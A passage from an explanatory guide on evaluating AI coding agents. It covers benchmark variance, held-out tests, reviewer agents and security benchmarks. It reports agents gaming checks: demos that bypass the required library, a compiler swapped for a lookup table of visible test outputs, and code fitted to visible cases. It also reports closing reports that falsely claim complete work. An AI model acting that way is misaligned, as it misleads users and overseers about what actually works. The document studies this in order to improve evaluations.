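| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 |

The figures after "±" are standard errors. Tran and colleagues attribute 92.5% of the variance to rebuilding for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 92.1% for GPT-5.2 and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest to the evaluator. These shares come from squaring the standard errors for rebuilding and regrading, then dividing the rebuilding square by the sum of both. But the evaluator graded the fresh builds too, so their variance already includes its inconsistency. Subtracting the evaluator's variance from that of the fresh builds, instead of adding the two, gives shares of 92%, 91% and 64%, so rebuilding still accounts for more of the variance than regrading.

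The two columns nearly agree for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frozen builds scored almost twice as high as the fresh ones, and Tran and colleagues don't explain why. The frozen set may have scored high by chance. If the standard error of 3.5 describes the average of five complete sets, single sets would typically vary by about 8 points, and a gap of 18 would be unusual but possible. The two groups might also differ in some other way, such as the date or harness version.

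Whatever the cause, an evaluator with only the frozen builds would have reported 37.6% with a standard error of one point. That result measures those six programs precisely, but it is a poor guide to what Gemini 3.1 Pro would build next time. Regrading the same builds can't reveal this, so money for repeat tests is better spent on fresh builds.

When the number of builds is fixed, building 60 different applications once gives a more precise average than building 20 applications three times, because it reduces the effect of both variation between applications and variation between builds. But writing and checking 40 new specifications is much more work than running an agent again. Repeat builds are especially useful when the conditions are similar, such as two specification formats given to the same model. Wang compared two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified and found that the noise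 from repeated attempts was about six times the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 attempts per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one attempt.

Three builds of each of 50 applications give 150 scores, but these scores are not independent, because attempts at the same hard application tend to fail together. The evaluator should average the three scores for each application before calculating the paired differences. Treating all 150 as independent would make the error bars too small.

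## When the agent builds for the check instead of the specification

Vibe Code Bench hides its tests until the agent has finished building, but in everyday use people often give the agent a test suite and tell it to keep working until everything passes. This is a sensible way to get working software, but the agent then aims to pass the tests, which is a much more definite goal than meeting a specification, and it may neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

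Suppose the notes specification also required the sharing rules to be in a separate module, so that a phone app could use them later. Browser tests can confirm that Ben can't change Ana's note, but they can't show whether he is stopped by the module or by a few lines in the sharing page. An agent that works until the tests pass might write those few lines and leave the module unused.

### Eighteen builds of one table component

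Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, set up a task with this kind of gap. Two coding agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components. Users can sort and select the table's rows, resize its columns and navigate it with the arrow keys. The original uses the React framework, and the new version had to use Angular. The agents could read all the original code, so the specification left little doubt about how the table should behave. The task also required a library that other programmers could reuse in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos". Both agents ran in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced both.

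The check consisted of 222 browser tests. Browser tests can test a component only when an application displays it, so these ran on a demo application with example pages. An agent that ran the tests saw each test's name, such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column", and whether it passed, but couldn't read the test code. The original table passes all 222 tests, and so would a correct library with a demo that used it.

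Each agent built the library three times under each of three conditions:

- *No tests.* The agent had to verify its work against the original and stop when it believed the library was complete and correct.
- *Tests with a warning.* The agent could run the tests, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Tests without the warning.* The instructions told the agent to fix failing tests, and to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

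The table gives the number of tests passed in all 18 runs. The figures in brackets show how many of four important parts of the library were missing or unused by the demo.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

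Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, but these didn't cover behaviour such as dragging a column edge. One agent considered testing in a browser, decided its unit tests were enough, and missed 33 of the 222 behaviours.

With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222 of them. In seven of those 11 runs, the demo did some of the library's work itself. The most extreme case was a single 1,758-line file with no library, which passed 221 tests.

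### Disabling the library to see whether anything breaks

Ma and colleagues found this out by auditing the code for the four parts of the table that have to remember something: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they located the library code and the demo page that the tests used, then checked whether the page called the library. Imports that only supplied type labels didn't count, because they don't run any library code. In the 12 runs with tests available, they found 12 cases where the library implemented a part but the demo never called it, and eight where the library didn't implement the part.

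They then confirmed the audit by ablation (disabling a component to see what depends on it). They replaced the library function that did the work with one that had the same name and inputs but did nothing, so the project still compiled, and reran the relevant tests.

Column resizing shows the difference most clearly. One GPT-5.5 build and one Claude build both passed all 222 tests, including all 29 for resizing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the resizing function in each library, 12 of the 29 tests failed for Claude's build, but none failed for GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5's demo page had its own resizing code, and nothing used the library's version.

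The number of tests passed did not change for any of the 12 unused parts, just as it had not for GPT-5.5's resizing code. It fell for all three parts that the audit had classed as used, though for one of them it fell by only 7 of 34. The important sign of unused code is therefore an unchanged score, since even a small drop shows that the demo uses the code.

An unused library is harder to notice than a missing one because the files are there, the functions have sensible names, and the agent can report that all tests pass. The passing tests are not evidence that the library works, since they never ran its code.

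Even when the demo used the library, some of the surrounding work was missing. When Claude had no tests available, all three of its builds included the file needed to publish the library, and each had 10 or 11 files of unit tests. Its six builds with tests available had neither. The missing publishing file partly reflects a change of build tool. The missing unit tests are easier to explain, since the agent already had 222 tests.

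### What 18 runs can establish

In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent had access to the tests but never used them. It opened the help text once, built a library in about nine minutes and stopped. The library passed 161 tests, about as many as the builds without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests causes the problem, not just having them. This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a single run, and the agent built no demo that could have bypassed the library.

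The same difficulty affects the whole no-tests condition. To score those six libraries, Ma and colleagues wrote the demos themselves and made them call the library, so no demo could bypass it and the audit could only have found missing parts. By its own definition, the audit should perhaps have found one, because one of Claude's libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation. The scores also depend on the demos, since an early version of one supplied some navigation that the library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148.

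Unlike the other agents, those with tests also received a copy of the original's example pages and had to build matching pages before the tests would run. This may have drawn their attention to the demo before they saw any test results.

So the contrast between seven of 12 runs and none of six probably overstates how much the tests changed the agents' behaviour. The difference between the agents is uncertain too. Five of GPT-5.5's six runs with tests available bypassed or omitted part of the library, compared with two of Claude's six. If the agents were equally prone to doing this, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. These runs also split five to two between the two sets of instructions, so it is just as unclear whether the warning helped.

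An agent can get a near-perfect score on fair tests without delivering what the task required, even when it can't read the tests' code. This happened seven times in the experiment. Ma and colleagues leave open how common it is with other tasks and agents.

### Visible tests and tests kept back

An evaluator can look for a similar problem in behaviour by showing the agent some tests and withholding others. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 programs, from a reader for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Each visible test covered one feature, while the withheld tests combined several. For a database, the visible tests separately covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and the withheld tests did all three in one query.

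The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden tests. Its grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added, because the agent had written separate code for each feature.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means scoring well without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. But tests that combine features are harder, so even an agent that had never seen the visible tests would probably do worse on the combined ones. Zhao and colleagues also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare.

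One agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search program around the agent chose the lookup table because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

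*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger gaps when coding agents built other agents, such as one for translating scientific papers. For each task, the builder saw two example cases but not the six used for the final score. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Part of this gap comes from requirements that the written task included but the examples didn't cover.

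Five other tasks, in which the builder had to improve an existing agent, give a cleaner comparison because both sets of cases came from the same pool. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the others. Some of that difference is luck, since Wang and colleagues kept the version with the best visible score. But in 14 of the 25 runs, they found code written to fit the visible cases. One builder sorted tasks by keyword and supplied instructions for the categories it had seen. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the rest.

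Despite these results, evaluators have reason to show the builder some tests. When Wang and colleagues gave the builder no example cases for the paper translator, all three attempts scored zero. With two examples, the average was 34.3. On a task that converted documents into slides, two examples raised the average from 4.2 to 33.5. Another two examples didn't improve the translator, and the slides score fell to 15.2. With only three runs per condition, the fall may be due to chance, but the first two examples were clearly useful.

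More realistic visible tests also have mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. On several other programs, it barely changed. A harder visible test can reveal a problem, but that doesn't help much if the agent can't fix it.

Visible tests can also raise pass rates by revealing names. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied agents that receive successive requests for the same project and found that seeing the tests from earlier requests raised pass rates by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The earlier tests protected existing features from regressions, which is an improvement users would notice. They also revealed function names and conventions that later tests relied on, which helps agents pass those tests without making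 the application noticeably better for users.

### Why self-testing can still help

All this may seem to conflict with the 0.72 correlation that Tran and colleagues found between browser use and score in Vibe Code Bench. That correlation doesn't simply reflect busier agents doing better, because the number of file edits was almost uncorrelated with score (0.09).

With only 16 models, the 95% interval for the browser correlation is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.90. A correlation across models also can't show that a given model would improve if it tested more.

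The two findings are compatible because the agents were checking different things. In Vibe Code Bench, an agent opens the application it will deliver and uses the specification to decide what to test. It never sees the workflows used to score it. If Ana's note disappears after a reload, the agent can find the fault and fix the application itself.

In the Fluent UI experiment, the agents had the scoring tests, which ran on the demo instead of the library. Every repair made the demo better, whether or not it improved the library. The tests were still very effective at improving the demo, since no build made without access to them passed more than 189 tests. The harm was to the library, which the tests didn't check.

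Agents also have to test the product the way people will use it. The Fluent UI agents without browser tests checked their work with unit tests, which were poor at finding faults in dragging and keyboard navigation.

Experiments suggest that telling an agent to test its work has a modest effect. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to write extra test cases and run the finished agent from start to finish, the average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for the paper translator and from 29.6 to 31.2 for the slides. Both changes were well within the variation between runs. The evidence supports letting an agent run its application and encouraging it to do so, but not expecting a large gain from the instruction alone.

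### A separate agent as reviewer

Another option is to have a different agent check the work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a harness, testing seven models on about 30 terminal tasks and 30 bug fixes, with three attempts at each. In four of the designs, a separate critic received the task, the agent's changes and sometimes a record of how the agent had worked. The critic could run the result but not modify it. If it found a problem, the agent had one chance to fix it.

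| Who checks, and when | Terminal tasks | Bug fixes | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, after an instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 points | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| The agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 |
| A separate critic, before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

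The critic gave the most consistent gains for a small extra cost, but its advantage over self-checking is smaller when it is compared with cheaper self-checking designs instead of the most expensive ones. One cheaper design, which told the agent to recheck its work when 80% of the time had passed, gained 4.8 and 4.1 points at 1.13 and 1.20 times the normal cost. With so few tasks, differences of one or two points between designs mean little.

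The best evidence on complete applications comes from 18 visual tasks, including games, a spreadsheet and a task board. In blind comparisons, people judged builds made with and without added checks. Builds made with a critic won a larger share of comparisons than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points on average. But much of this comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, whose margins were 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged only about 4 to 13 points. That is still encouraging, but someone using a different model shouldn't expect the overall average gain.

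A critic can help by trying a case the agent didn't consider. In one task, an agent translated an old banking program from COBOL to Python and found that its outputs matched. The critic then tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign into a field that had no room for one, which corrupted the record. The agent fixed the error and passed the final tests, which were separate from the critic's.

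Giving the critic more information about the agent's work didn't reliably help. On the visual tasks, critics that saw only the task and the changes did better than those that also read the agent's record. On the other tasks, reading the record raised the critic's own costs by 29–43%. Reading it may also make the critic more likely to adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

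Checking can also come too late or cause damage. One critic correctly found that a program failed to clean up after cancelled jobs, but the agent ran out of time before finishing the fix. In another run, an agent rechecked a website by publishing test text to it, never restored the original, and failed. Agents should therefore use a copy for any test that changes data.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes how a woman without formal software training used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. A separate agent reviewed each change without seeing the builder's conversation, and she tried the result on a private copy before approving it. Other agents occasionally audited the whole system. The evidence comes from two interviews with her and six months of project records.

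Her project had accumulated checks for 69 (82.1%) of 84 concerns drawn from four outside sources on security and health privacy. She hadn't used those sources when developing the checks, so this is good coverage for someone without training. But the coverage only shows that relevant checks existed. Ferris and Bonilla don't count the faults the reviewing agents found, or compare the project with one that had no reviewers. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the builder, so they might have shared its blind spots.

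Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks don't run and 88 of the other 90 pass, that method gives a pass rate of 97.8%, although only 88% of all the checks passed.

The most damaging monitor wrongly flagged long-running jobs as failures and repeatedly triggered an automatic repair that disrupted the platform. Ferris and Bonilla argue that reviewers need limited authority as well as good evidence. An evaluator can therefore let a reviewing agent report faults but not change the build, and can count every planned check whether or not it ran.

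A reviewer that helps the agent during the build is part of the setup being compared, like the model or the harness. It shouldn't also give the final score, because the agent has already had a chance to adapt its work to that reviewer.

### What the evaluator can change

The evaluator first has to decide whether agents may see any tests. Agents should see none if the comparison is meant to show what someone gets from a written request alone. If it is meant to reflect a team that develops with tests, the evaluator should give every agent the same tests and keep others back for the final score.

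The tests kept back need different data and should also combine requirements. For the notes application, the agent could have the basic tests for each feature, while the evaluator keeps these:

| Combination | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and searching | Ana changes "buy milk" to "buy bread" | A search for "bread" finds the note and a search for "milk" doesn't |
| Sharing and deleting | Ana shares a note with Ben, then deletes it | Ben can no longer open it |
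| Sharing and restarting | Ana shares a note, and the evaluator restarts the application | Ben can still read the note but not change it |

The original specification already implies all three results. The evaluator should report the visible and kept-back scores separately, and use the kept-back score to compare agents. A large gap between the scores is a reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove that the agent exploited the tests, because the combined tests may be harder. The evaluator also shouldn't return the kept-back results to the agent for repairs and then use the same tests for the final score.

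Holding out whole tasks makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the scored applications. Vibe Code Bench does this with 50 public tasks and 50 separate ones for the leaderboard. The benchmark doesn't show what happens when an agent can run some of the tests for the application it is building, because agents don't see the test workflows in either set.

When the specification requires a particular form of deliverable, that form needs its own acceptance criterion. For a library, the evaluator can install it in a new, small application and use each required part once. This is a more direct test than looking for a folder called `lib`, but it takes some work. Ma and colleagues wrote demos for the six libraries that lacked one, and these ranged from 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code. A demo that only checks whether each part works at all could be much shorter. If the specification doesn't require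 a library, the agent should be free to put its code anywhere.

Ablation is useful when a required part exists but might not be doing anything. For the separate sharing module in the notes application, the evaluator would:

1. Make a copy of the build and confirm that the sharing tests pass.
2. Replace the module's permission check with one that always allows access.
3. Rebuild the application from scratch, so that no old code remains in use.
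4. Rerun the tests and see whether Ben can now change Ana's note.

If Ben still can't change it, the module may be unused, or the database may enforce the same rule as a sensible second layer of protection. The evaluator should therefore trace what blocked Ben before failing the build. Disabling something the tests certainly need, such as the login page, also helps confirm that edits to the code reach the running application. Evaluators use a similar technique when they plant faults to test the evaluation itself, but here the purpose is to find out whether the application uses the code it was supposed to contain.

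Finally, the evaluator can compare the agent's closing report with the build. In the Fluent UI experiment, one GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had added services for selection, sorting and column sizing. The files existed, but the demo used none of them. Another said its component library was complete, although the library had no working code for those three functions. Both agents reported that all 222 tests had passed.

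Wang and colleagues found false claims of this kind in a minority of the closing reports they checked. The builders' own records contradicted six of the 42 reports on agents built from scratch and three of the 19 on improved agents. All nine claimed that the work was complete, and the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure.

An evaluator can make this comparison easier by requiring the agent to list where it implemented each requirement and how it tested it. A person or a reviewing agent can then open the named files and repeat some of the tests. Evaluators should count false claims separately from failed requirements, because false claims affect how much the user has to check. A user who is told that sharing is unfinished knows what to fix, but if the agent wrongly reports that sharing works, Ana may not find out until Ben has changed her note.

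## What an application that passes may still get wrong

An agent can follow the specification honestly, include no unused library, pass every test, and still deliver an application that fails its users. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but can't prove that none remain. Each test tries one input in one situation. The notes application's search field accepts any text, so a test that searches for "milk" leaves nearly every possible search untried.

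Testers also need to know the right answer to each test. They call the source of that answer an oracle, which may be a specification, an older program or a person. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) discusses programs that have no oracle, or whose right answers take too much effort to work out. A few outcomes, such as a crash, are wrong in almost any program. Barr and co-authors call this an implicit oracle in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). For everything else, testers of a new application rely mostly on its specification, which leaves many behaviors undefined. For example, the specification doesn't define whether Ana's search for "cafe" should find her note "café at noon", so a fair test has to accept either result.

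### What twenty passes can establish

Suppose an evaluator draws 20 uses at random from everything people will ever do with the application, and all 20 succeed. The reasoning about planted faults applies here too. With *p* now standing for the share of uses that fail, its upper limit is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

At 95% confidence, the application could still fail in up to about one use in seven. Lowering that limit to below 1% would take 299 passes in a row.

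Even this modest bound doesn't apply to acceptance criteria, because they aren't a random sample. The evaluator bases them on the features in the specification, and the agent worked from the same specification, so it probably accounted for the same cases. If all 20 criteria used short notes and one user at a time, running them a hundred times wouldn't show whether the application handles long notes or simultaneous users.

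The bound can be too high or too low. Few ordinary users will try to open someone else's private note, so a build that fails R8 might still work in nearly every real use. But an attacker looks for the one request that the application handles wrongly. To apply the formula properly, an evaluator would need to sample from a log of real use, which a new application doesn't have.

### Odd inputs, simultaneous users and crashes

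Test data tends to be simple. An entry such as "Buy milk" has no apostrophe, emoji or line break, and it is neither empty nor 100,000 characters long. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simple tests can miss. It had 15 models build 36 programs in a total of 196 stages, and ran hidden tests after each stage. The core tests covered behaviour that the specification stated or showed, while others covered errors and less obvious cases. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests in about two-thirds of stages, but it passed every test of the new behaviour, which the paper calls the "iso" rule, in only 28.1%. About 58% of the stages that a core-only check would have accepted therefore contained another fault.

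An evaluator can narrow this gap by testing every text field with a short list of awkward inputs. All of them can share one expected result: the application either stores exactly what the user typed or visibly refuses it.

Simultaneous use causes faults that no single-user test can reveal. In the room-booking application, the server might check that an hour is free and then save the booking. If two members click "Reserve" at almost the same moment, this can happen:

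| Order | Ana's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server finds ten o'clock free | |
| 2 | | The server finds ten o'clock free |
| 3 | The server saves Ana's booking | |
| 4 | | The server saves Ben's booking |

A tester who books an hour as Ana and then tries to book it again as Ben will always see the second booking refused, and so will a browser agent that works through one step at a time. To expose double bookings that happen only when requests arrive together, a script can send 50 bookings for the same hour at once and check that exactly one succeeds. The script should repeat this for several different hours, because the order of events varies. The usual fix is a database rule that forbids two bookings for the same hour.

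*SWE-WebDevBench* (Saxena, Trivedi and Jyothi) evaluated six platforms that build applications from prompts and reported scores as low as 6% for handling simultaneous use.

An application that passes may still lose data in a crash. The hand inspection would not expose this fault, because its orderly restart gives the server time to finish what it is doing, while a power cut can stop it partway through a change. Suppose the application edits a note by deleting the old text and then writing the new. If the server crashes between the two steps, Ana loses both versions. A database transaction prevents this by making both changes or neither.

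To test whether saved data survives a crash, a script can save numbered notes one after another while the evaluator stops the server abruptly, for example with `docker compose kill`. After a restart, every note that the application had confirmed as saved should be present and complete. The note being saved when the server stopped may be missing, but it should not be partly written. If the application makes backups, the evaluator should also restore one on a fresh machine.

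### A rule on the page but not on the server

Testing R8 through the page can miss a leak. If the server sends Ben all of Ana's notes and the page hides them, he sees none of them when he searches or opens her private note's web address. The build then passes even though the private note is on his computer.

A direct request to the server exposes the leak:

1. Log in as Ana and open the network panel in the browser's developer tools, which lists the requests that the page sends.
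2. Open the private note and find the request that fetched it. Suppose its address is `/api/notes/17` and the reply contains "surprise party".
3. Log in as Ben in another browser and copy one of his own requests, which carries the proof that he has logged in.
4. Change the address in Ben's request to `/api/notes/17` and send it. The reply should contain none of Ana's text.
5. Do the same with the requests that list and search notes, then with those that change and delete them. Finally, send them all without any login.

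Ana's own successful request is the control. If the page sends requests directly to its database, as Supabase applications often do, those requests appear in the panel and the test works the same way.

This fault has exposed real users. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, cite an official vulnerability record for sites made with Lovable, a service that builds applications from prompts. The databases behind those sites had inadequate row-level security rules, so an attacker could reach users' data without logging in. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and leaving the code to it.)

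Deng and colleagues also audited 200 live applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91.0% of the applications had at least one. Broken access control was among the main problems. The audit doesn't show how many of these applications would have passed a functional test, but their owners evidently thought they worked well enough to publish. All 200 had public source code, so commercial applications may differ.

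### Working code that an attacker can break

*BaxBench* (2025) measures both function and security. Each of its 392 tasks is to write the server side of an application, and the benchmark then runs a set of attacks on every program that passes the functional tests. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

More recent results on the same kind of task are somewhat better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of BaxBench tasks with prompts that did not mention security. The attacks broke 22 of 73 working programs (30%). When the prompt included security advice written to match the tests, the attacks broke 9 of 58 (16%). Real users could hardly write such advice, because they don't know which attacks to expect.

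The newest comparable benchmark, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gives much worse figures. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities, with the code around each one removed. Each case becomes three tasks: filling in the missing functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The specifications describe only what the code should do. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

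Thorough functional testing can miss security flaws. Kimi K3 wrote a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. It also wrote 33 checks, fixed a fault they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it had used a file reader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed the security tests.

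Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with the reminder | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

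The reminder helped three of the four models considerably, with almost no loss of function. But nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions still had the vulnerability.

These figures don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary applications are insecure. Wu and colleagues started from code that had already contained a vulnerability, and favoured cases with large fixes in large projects. Some models also seem to have reproduced the original project from memory, including its vulnerability, which is less likely with a new application.

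The pattern across types of fault is probably more general. Models avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, in 34.3% of attempts. When they had to withhold information that the specification never called private, they succeeded in one of 144 attempts. A careful programmer adds a bounds check without being asked, but someone has to decide which data is private. The notes specification states its privacy rule, so an agent has a better chance of following it.

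A successful attack proves that an application is insecure, but an application that withstands every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to others. A clean report from a scanner that reads the code is even weaker evidence of security. When the data company Appen tested 21 AI models on 141 known vulnerabilities, the best model missed nearly four in ten (Sinanan-Singh, 2026, *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*).

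Suppose half of all builds contain exactly one vulnerability, and a scanner finds 60% of vulnerabilities with no false alarms. Out of 100 builds, it would flag 30 of the 50 vulnerable ones and report the other 70 builds as clean, although 20 of those 70 (29%) are vulnerable.

A scanner may also lack the information it needs. It can recognise a password stored as plain text, but it can't flag Ben's access to note 17 as wrong unless someone supplies the rule. The permission settings may not even be in the code. A scanner's warnings are still worth reading, such as those SonarQube gave for the finished projects in Marceca and colleagues' study, but you can conclude much less from a lack of warnings.

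### Whether a pass survives the next request

An application that meets every current requirement may still be hard to change later. In SlopCodeBench, an agent builds each of 36 programs in three to eight stages, extending its own earlier code. It starts each stage without the previous conversation and never sees the tests. None of the 15 models, including the best, GPT-5.5, got any program through all its stages without a fault. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, although later stages may simply have been harder.

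The "strict" rule, under which GPT-5.5 solved only 14.8% of stages, also requires all the tests from earlier stages to pass. So in almost half of the stages where the new work passed its own tests, at least one earlier test failed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code was decaying. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through it, and its weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. "Erosion" is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 360, or 44%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code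 and 34% in 473 Python projects by human developers, and it rose during 77% of the agents' attempts.

Erosion hardly predicted whether the next stage would pass (correlation −0.02). It predicted the next stage's cost slightly better (0.17), but lines of code were a stronger predictor of cost (0.50). Instructing GPT-5.5 to write leaner code cut its erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages that passed everything fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Eroded code may well cause more trouble over years of maintenance. Over a handful of stages, though, requesting a change and testing the result is a much better check than a code-quality score.

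In EvoWeb, Nukrai and colleagues had 14 models each build 32 web applications through ten successive requests. After each follow-up request, a browser agent ran three tests of the new feature, one of how that feature worked with an earlier one, and one of an earlier feature on its own. To calculate the main score, from 0 to 1, the researchers assumed that a user gives up once the result of a request falls below some level of quality, and averaged over all possible levels. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and Kimi K3 scored 0.684, too close to rank one above the other. By the same method, the best models would keep a user for about 7.3 of the ten requests.

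The eight models scored lowest on combinations of features, averaging 0.51, compared with 0.55 for new features and 0.58 for earlier ones. In Claude Haiku 4.5's applications, each page often kept its own copy of the data, so a record added on one page didn't appear on the others. The compile-and-serve rule would have caught few of these failures. Builds failed after at most 3.1% of requests for any model, while runtime errors affected up to 36.6% and became more frequent as the applications grew.

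*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* gives the most direct evidence on whether early passes last. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which an agent extends an existing project through two to eight stages. Among requirements that had passed and were tested again later, 11.4% failed. A pass is therefore a fairly good sign that a single requirement will keep working, but a much weaker sign that a whole application will. If each of the notes application's eight requirements had an independent 11.4% chance of breaking, all eight would keep working only 38% of the time, or somewhat more often if failures tend to occur together.

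When a stage failed and the agent received a failure report, it got everything right within two rounds only 15.4% of the time. Part of the problem was how the agents tested their own work. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent had not tested what the user would do, or had tested an internal part instead.

FeatureLoop also shows how well a one-shot score predicts success in longer work. The 12 models completed 40.3% of tasks on average when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. Across the models, the first and last of these scores correlate at 0.74, or 0.58 without the weakest model. Grok 4.6 came second to last with all the requirements at once (27.9%), but with stages and failure reports it reached 63.9% and overtook three models.

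Smaller studies have found similar results. In *FlowCheck* (2026), three coding systems each built, extended, reorganised and modified the same four applications. Manual checks found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

Hidden faults can also spread as a project grows. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases, so a separate request for a security review is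 probably worthwhile.

For the notes application, an evaluator could add two follow-up requests, such as folders and a way to withdraw a share, then retest the eight original requirements along with the new ones. The request to withdraw a share is particularly useful because it changes a rule that several parts of the application have to follow.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The notes specification doesn't mention what happens if Ana forgets her password. An application with no way to reset it would pass every criterion and still lock her out of her notes. Tests derived from the specification can't reveal this omission, because they check only the behavior the specification describes.

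Agents would solve only part of the problem by reading requests better. FeatureLoop contains 147 groups of requirements that users add after the first request. Of these, 85 depend on something the user had not yet said or nobody had yet discovered. Only 42 continue in a direction that earlier requests supported, and an agent could have worked out the exact behaviour and safely built it early for just 16 of those.

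A general checklist can catch commonly omitted features, such as password resets, data export, account deletion and keyboard-only use. The evaluator should record these separately from failed requirements, since the agent was never asked for them. Omissions specific to one group of users are easier to find by letting a few people from that group use the application for a week and noting where they get stuck.

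SWE-WebDevBench assesses each platform as if it were a software agency. It uses 25 main measures and 43 diagnostic ones, and covers the work of product managers, engineers and operations staff. Platforms must modify applications as well as create them, and the evaluation includes how much human work remains before launch. Saxena and colleagues found that platforms often reduced detailed business requirements to an oversimplified plan, and that polished pages could hide a missing or broken server side. None scored above 60% for engineering quality or above 65% for security, where the target was 90%.

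The results cover six platforms in three business areas, and Saxena and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalise. Readers also have to decide which of the 68 measures matter. Someone building a private notes application might care far more about the security score than about the rest.

### When further checks are worth their price

Functional checks are enough for many evaluations. If five colleagues will try a prototype for an afternoon with invented data, for example, a leaked note does no harm and nobody will have to maintain the code.

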